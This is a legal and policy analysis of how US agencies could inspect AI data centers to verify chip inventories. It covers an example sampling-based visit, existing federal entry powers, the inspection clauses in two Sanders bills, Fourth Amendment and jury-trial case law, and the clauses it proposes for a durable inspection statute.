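Suppose a data hall has 300 racks with 72 chips each, or 21,600 chips, belonging to three tenants in separate locked cages. An agency wants to know whether the declared chips are there and genuine. It already has the inventory, and its warrant names the operator, all three tenants and their racks. The visit might go like this:

1. The inspectors arrive unannounced and ask for access within two hours. The tenants use that time to turn off screens and cover labels that reveal customers' names or network designs.
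2. An escort leads the inspectors along a fixed route. They leave their phones and laptops outside, count the racks and trays, and compare the totals with the inventory.
3. The inspectors draw 300 serial numbers at random from the inventory, so that nobody can prepare those chips in advance.
4. Each tenant's technician sends a fresh random number to the selected chips, which sign it with their built-in cryptographic keys. The inspectors check the signatures on a separate computer that the agency and the tenants have both examined. The reply identifies the chip and contains none of the tenant's data.
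5. For ten of the chips, the technician briefly switches off the tray to confirm that the chip stops responding. Otherwise, a chip that someone had moved to another country could answer over the network.
6. The tenants review the inspectors' notes for trade secrets before the inspectors leave, but can't change the results. A sealed copy of any disputed page goes to a judge.

A sample of 300 chips is enough to catch fairly small frauds. If 1 percent of the chips, or 216, were missing or fake, the chance that all 300 selected chips would be genuine is about 0.99 to the 300th power, or 5 percent, so the inspectors would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad chip. To have the same chance of catching a fraud involving 0.1 percent of the chips, they would have to test roughly 3,000.

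Inspectors could deal with a failed test or an uncooperative tenant without reading any files. One failed test would not prove smuggling, because chips break and technicians replace them. The tenant could show the inspectors the replacement record, along with either the broken chip or the manufacturer's receipt for its return. If a tenant refused to open its cage despite the warrant, the inspectors could seal the door, finish the other two cages and ask the court to enforce the warrant.

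## US statutes and bills that could authorize entry to data centers

Federal inspectors can already enter American data centers to check, for example, that the wiring is safe for workers or that the backup generators meet pollution rules. No federal law clearly lets them enter to count AI chips or investigate a training run. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced two bills that would regulate AI far more directly. One of them would let officials inspect data centers, though it describes this power in two words.

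### What existing federal powers allow

| Law | What officials may do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Demand reports and testimony; inspect records, premises and property | Administering the Act, which supports supplies for national defense |
| Export Control Reform Act | Demand and inspect records; inspect, search and detain controlled goods | Enforcing export controls |
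| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 8 | Enter any workplace and inspect conditions and equipment | Protecting workers |
| Clean Air Act, section 114 | Enter the premises of a pollution source, copy required records and sample emissions | Controlling air pollution |

The Defense Production Act comes closest to a general power of entry. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the President direct private industry toward military needs. Section 705 authorizes inspections of any person's "premises or property" when necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. Officials must first define the inspection's scope and purpose and confirm that no other agency already has adequate data. Anyone who willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year.

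The government has used the Act for AI before, but only to get reports. In 2023 President Joe Biden used it to make developers report their largest training runs, and in 2024 BIS, the export control agency, proposed collecting such reports every quarter under section 705. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Most of the Act is temporary. A renewal passed in 2018 ran until September 30, 2025, and it is unclear whether any later extension reaches December 2026. Section 705 provides that its powers last for two years after the Act ends, so they would last until at least September 2027. But the Act's expiry clause also covers section 705, so a company could argue that these powers expired with the Act's other temporary provisions. Even if section 705 is in force, the U.S. Supreme Court would very probably require a warrant for inspections under it. The section does not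 mention warrants, and the Court required one under the similarly broad workplace safety law in *Barlow's*.

Export control officials can inspect controlled goods, including chips, but the Export Control Reform Act does not give them a general right to enter the buildings where people use those goods. A company does not break export rules just by running its chips in Texas. If officials suspected it of smuggling chips abroad, they would need a criminal warrant to search the site.

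The Occupational Safety and Health Act applies to workplaces with employees, which include almost every data center. It lets inspectors examine all "pertinent" conditions and equipment. A badly grounded server rack is pertinent because it can endanger workers, but the number of chips in it usually isn't.

The Clean Air Act applies because data centers have diesel generators, and some also burn gas to make their own electricity. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspectors can enter such a site and copy the records it has to keep. At a site that runs on its own gas turbines, fuel and emissions records would help estimate how much power the chips use. The Act makes emissions data public even if the company considers the figures a trade secret, so an AI regulator could read them.

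### Using one agency's power for another purpose

In August 2010, state inspectors checked a barbershop near Orlando, Florida, and found nothing wrong. Two days later, licensing officials returned with sheriff's deputies, some in masks and ballistic vests. The deputies handcuffed barbers and searched the shop. The officials defended this as another license inspection. In *Berry v. Leslie* (2014), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and nearby states, held that a criminal raid disguised as an administrative inspection is unreasonable.

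Lawmakers usually grant a power of entry to solve a particular problem, and the reasons for allowing the search apply only to that problem. A judge who approves a workplace safety inspection weighs the danger to workers against the intrusion, but does not consider the danger of an AI model, and the warrant would not mention one. If AI officials sent a workplace safety inspector to read OpenAI's training logs, the search would exceed both the safety law and the warrant.

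Officials have more freedom with what they learn by accident. A safety inspector who noticed a row of empty racks while checking the wiring could generally tell BIS, unless a confidentiality rule forbade it. BIS could then use the tip to apply for its own warrant. The inspector could not open closed racks to look for more missing chips, and a court would be suspicious if BIS had suggested the visit.

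### The inspection clause in the moratorium bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, energy costs and other subjects. Senator Sanders introduced it on March 25, 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee.

The bill would cover any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale," a phrase the bill does not define. It would also cover a site if it has more than 20 megawatts of power capacity or peak demand and either can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or uses certain kinds of liquid cooling. At Abilene's rate of about 2 kilowatts per chip, 20 megawatts would supply about 10,000 chips, and one rack of 72 chips would need about 144 kilowatts. Any modern site for training large models would therefore qualify.

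The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on each site's energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages, jobs, financing and subsidies. To "obtain and verify" information about these subjects and the moratorium, the Secretary could issue subpoenas, send written questions, make future permits depend on compliance, or verify the information by "conducting inspections."

The bill adds nothing to those two words. It does not cover:

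- when inspectors may come, or how often;
- how much notice they must give;
- which areas, equipment and records they may examine;
- whether they need a warrant;
- what happens if a company refuses;
- how inspectors should treat tenants and their secrets.

The clause may have been an afterthought. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, describes the data that the Energy Department would collect but does not mention inspections or subpoenas.

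A court would probably read the clause in S. 4214 as allowing inspections with consent or an administrative warrant rather than strike it down, because judges prefer interpretations that keep a law constitutional. They also don't expect Congress to list every investigative method. In *Dow Chemical*, the aerial photography case, the Supreme Court held that an agency with regulatory authority generally has the usual means of carrying it out. A magistrate judge could therefore issue a warrant under the bill if the Energy Department wrote a neutral plan for choosing sites.

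A clause with no limits on time, place or scope would not support warrantless entry, even if data centers were closely regulated, because it would fail the last of *Burger*'s conditions. Inspectors also could not break in, because the bill, like the liquor law in *Colonnade*, does not authorize force.

The bill's purpose would limit what inspectors could examine under a warrant. They could read power and water meters, measure noise and check payroll records. They might also be able to count chips, if adding chips qualifies as "upgrading" an existing site. The bill doesn't define upgrading, but replacing a broken chip presumably would not qualify, so inspectors would need an initial inventory to tell whether chips had been added. The verification clause would not let them examine what the chips were training.

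Oracle could also object that its equipment at Abilene falls outside the bill's definition of a data center. The bill defines a data center as buildings and equipment that the same company or its affiliates own or operate, but Crusoe operates the buildings and Oracle owns the racks. Because the definition includes sites with several occupants, a court would probably find some way to cover Oracle's equipment, perhaps by treating it as a separate data center. The applicant for a warrant would still have to address the argument.

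The bill gives the Secretary little leverage over a company that refuses entry. It sets no fine, and the threat to withhold future permits means little during a moratorium on construction. Without a clearer statute, a court might not be able to order the company to allow entry. In *Marshall v. Gibson's Products* (1978), the Fifth Circuit, whose territory includes Texas, held that federal courts could not issue an injunction requiring a company to accept a workplace safety inspection, because Congress had not given them that power.

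### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more ambitious bill, S. 5493 in the Senate. It would permanently ban AI systems that outperform people in most domains or could overthrow humanity. It would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

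According to Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Neither the summary nor the news coverage mentions a right to enter premises, and it is unclear whether the bill itself contains one.

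Courts would probably not infer a right to enter data centers from a duty to monitor, because the department could monitor companies through reports, tests and remote access. The duty to supervise destruction supports such a right better, since an official can hardly confirm that every copy of a model is gone without examining the machines that held it. But a company facing a destruction order would already be accused of a serious crime, and a judge would expect a criminal warrant.

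The bill's penalties also make ordinary inspections harder. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty," according to the summary. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, and would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. One trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Reason argues that, based on the sponsors' descriptions, the leading companies' current models already have this ability.

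If Reason is right, almost any data center that stored a leading model would contain evidence of a crime. Oracle might "possess" OpenAI's model simply because the files are on its machines. An inspector's search for precursor traits would then be much closer to a criminal search than to a fire inspection. The department could reduce this problem by limiting routine inspections to chips, power and security, and leaving model testing to the approval process.

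A charter could include a duty to accept inspections. But it would bind the companies that build or sell AI, so it might cover OpenAI and not Crusoe, which controls physical access to the data center.

The sponsors' case for the bill would also help companies resist warrantless inspections under current law. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar complained that AI is "less regulated than the average food truck." A data center's lawyers would make much the same point to show that their client is not in a closely regulated industry.

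Another bill in Congress would subject leading AI developers to audits by private "independent verification organizations" licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The government would not have to hire its own experts, but the Fourth Amendment might still apply to audits that a regulator requires.

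Any bill that Congress hasn't passed will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders would then have to reintroduce both of his bills, which would be a good opportunity to write proper inspection clauses into them.

### A 24-hour inspection that the operator refuses

Suppose a data center has 100 megawatts of AI computing equipment, or about 50,000 chips in 694 racks. The site is due for its annual visit under a neutral plan, and nobody suspects a violation. At 9 a.m. on Monday, an agency announces that inspectors will arrive in 24 hours to count a sample of chips and check the network cables, and at 1 p.m. the operator refuses the inspection.

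In a day, ten crews could remove about 3,600 chips from such a site, or 7 percent of the total. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, the site could also perform 10^25 operations, the bill's threshold for advanced AI, in a little over two days. The agency's notice therefore includes an order to preserve logs and leave the equipment in place.

The table shows how the dispute might proceed under three possible statutes. The first makes consent to inspection a condition of the site's license, the second lets the agency get a warrant without telling the operator, and the third lets inspectors enter without a warrant. The times are plausible guesses.

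| Time | License condition | Ex parte warrant | Warrantless entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. (hour 0) | Agency sends notice | Agency sends notice | Agency sends notice |
| 1 p.m. (hour 4) | Operator refuses and says its consent was forced | Operator refuses and asks for a warrant | Operator refuses and asks a federal court to block the visit |
| 3 p.m. (hour 6) | Agency warns that it will suspend the license | Agency applies to a magistrate judge | Government lawyers file a reply |
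| 6 p.m. (hour 9) | Operator prepares a lawsuit | Judge issues the warrant | Judge holds a hearing by phone |
| 7 p.m. (hour 10) | No change | Inspectors arrive and start work | Judge probably blocks the visit |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. (hour 24) | Inspectors arrive and guards turn them away | Inspectors have been on site for 14 hours | Inspectors stay away |
| Tuesday afternoon | Agency suspends the license; operator asks a court to pause the suspension | Inspectors finish the count | Government considers an appeal or applies for a warrant |

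Under the license statute, the agency has strong leverage because it can threaten to suspend the operator's license, but it cannot force entry. Federal law usually requires an agency to give a license holder written notice and a chance to comply before suspending its license, though not when the violation is willful, as this one arguably is. The operator would argue that the license is an unconstitutional condition, citing the decision in favor of the Kansas kennel owners. The operator would probably win if it can't operate without the license and the statute offers no review before the suspension. The government's best reply would be that very large AI sites are closely regulated, but if they are, it would hardly need the operator's consent. Either way, the inspectors probably would not get in that week.

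The warrant statute works much better. Because the site was due for inspection, the agency had already prepared its application, and the judge only has to check the inspection plan, the site's place in it and the limits of the search. Because the operator refused entry, it gets 10 hours' warning instead of 24. If it still keeps the inspectors out, the judge can hold it in contempt, and federal marshals can enter by force if the statute allows it.

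The operator could still challenge the warrant, most likely by arguing that the agency had singled it out, that the warrant was too broad or that it didn't cover a tenant's racks. Good paperwork should defeat these objections. A judge might also ask why inspectors had to enter at night, but data centers run at all hours and the statute could permit night entry. The government would very probably win, but it could lose days if a judge agreed to hear the challenge before the inspectors went in. Congress could limit that delay by setting a deadline for the ruling.

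A statute authorizing warrantless inspections would probably not survive in court, although it looks like the most powerful option. Even a well-written law allowing unannounced inspections of very large AI data centers has only about a 36 percent chance of being upheld. If the law required notice, the chance would fall to perhaps 15 percent, because an agency that can wait 24 hours has time to get a warrant.

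If the statute allowed force and a judge did not block the visit in time, inspectors might enter the data center and see what they came to see, then lose the legal challenge a year later. But a court could exclude the evidence from some later proceedings, and an injunction could end the inspection program at every other site.

### Penalties for refusal and the right to a jury

Fines that deter a chemical plant may not deter a large data center. At the Abilene campus's cost per megawatt, a 100-megawatt site would cost about $3.8 billion, or roughly $2.1 million a day spread over five years. The chemical weapons law's maximum penalty for refusing an inspection, $25,000 a day, would add about 1 percent to that daily cost. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill, S. 2938, would fine advanced AI developers at least $1 million a day for failing to provide required information or for deploying a system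 without complying. A similar fine for refusing an inspection would be a much stronger deterrent.

Congress also has to decide who may impose the fine. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, tried the case before one of its own judges, and fined him and his firm $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that they had a right to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trials in the kinds of civil cases that English common law courts once heard. The Court reasoned that the fine was meant to punish and that the charge closely resembled common law fraud.

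Refusing an inspector is less like fraud, so the government could rely on *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977). In that case, the Court let an agency impose workplace safety fines without a jury because Congress had created new duties that the common law did not recognize. *Jarkesy* distinguished *Atlas Roofing* without overruling it, and a duty to admit data center inspectors would also be new. But the *Jarkesy* majority relied heavily on the fine being a punishment, and a fine of $1 million a day for refusing entry is plainly a punishment too.

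The government therefore has a reasonable argument for letting the agency impose the fine, but Congress would gain little by testing it. The agency could instead sue in federal district court, where the company could ask for a jury. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), a water pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a jury decides whether the defendant broke the law, but a judge may set the amount of the fine. A trial over a refused inspection should be short, because the main question for the jury would be whether the company kept out inspectors who had a warrant.

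Because a trial would be months away, the judge who issued the warrant also needs a faster way to get inspectors into the building. Civil contempt provides one. The judge can order a daily fine that stops as soon as the company lets inspectors in, and this doesn't require a jury because the fine is meant to make the company comply. A very large fine for past defiance would be criminal contempt, which does require one. The agency could also suspend the site's permission to add chips or start large training runs. *Jarkesy* concerned monetary penalties, and suspending a license is a more traditional agency function.

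Whatever the penalty, under *See* it should begin only after a judge has issued a warrant.

### Clauses for a durable inspection law

A statute that could survive a challenge, and still let inspectors in within a day, would need roughly these clauses:

1. Covered sites. The law applies to any site with more than 100 megawatts of AI computing equipment, including equipment that belongs to tenants. Connected buildings count as one site, so that a company can't avoid the threshold by dividing a campus among subsidiaries.
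2. Purpose and scope. Inspectors may check chips, network cables, power use, physical security and specified logs. They may not open model files, training data or user conversations during a routine visit.
3. Choice of sites. Each site gets one routine visit a year, on a date that software draws at random. The agency must record a permitted reason for any extra visit.
4. Notice. The agency may give up to 24 hours' notice or none. Sites keep a qualified escort on call, and from the moment notice arrives nobody may delete logs, move chips or change cables except for urgent repairs.
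5. Entry. Inspectors need consent from whoever controls each area, an administrative warrant or a genuine emergency. The agency may apply for the warrant ex parte and before its first visit.
6. Courts. A federal magistrate judge may issue the warrant, authorize entry at night and let marshals use reasonable force. A district judge must rule on any challenge within 24 hours.
7. Tenants. The warrant names each tenant whose equipment inspectors will examine. The law states how it changes the Stored Communications Act, and a customer gets notice and a hearing before inspectors receive its files.
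8. Secrets. Inspectors copy only what they need, keep it on secure machines and delete it by a fixed date. The same criminal penalties for leaks apply to officials, private auditors and foreign inspectors, and the owner can sue the United States for damages.
9. Refusal. A company pays nothing for asking for a warrant. If it defies one, the agency can seek up to $20,000 per megawatt per day in federal court, with a jury if the company wants it. That would be $2 million a day for a 100-megawatt site.
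10. Signs of a crime. Inspectors may report what they find to prosecutors, but must stop and get a criminal warrant before searching for more evidence of the crime.
11. Separate provisions. If a court strikes down one power, the others remain in force.

Congress might also want to allow entry without a warrant, in case courts later accept that large AI sites are closely regulated. It could do so "to the extent" the Fourth Amendment allows, as it did for nuclear inspections at two hours' notice. Inspectors would then keep their power to get a warrant even if courts rejected that argument.
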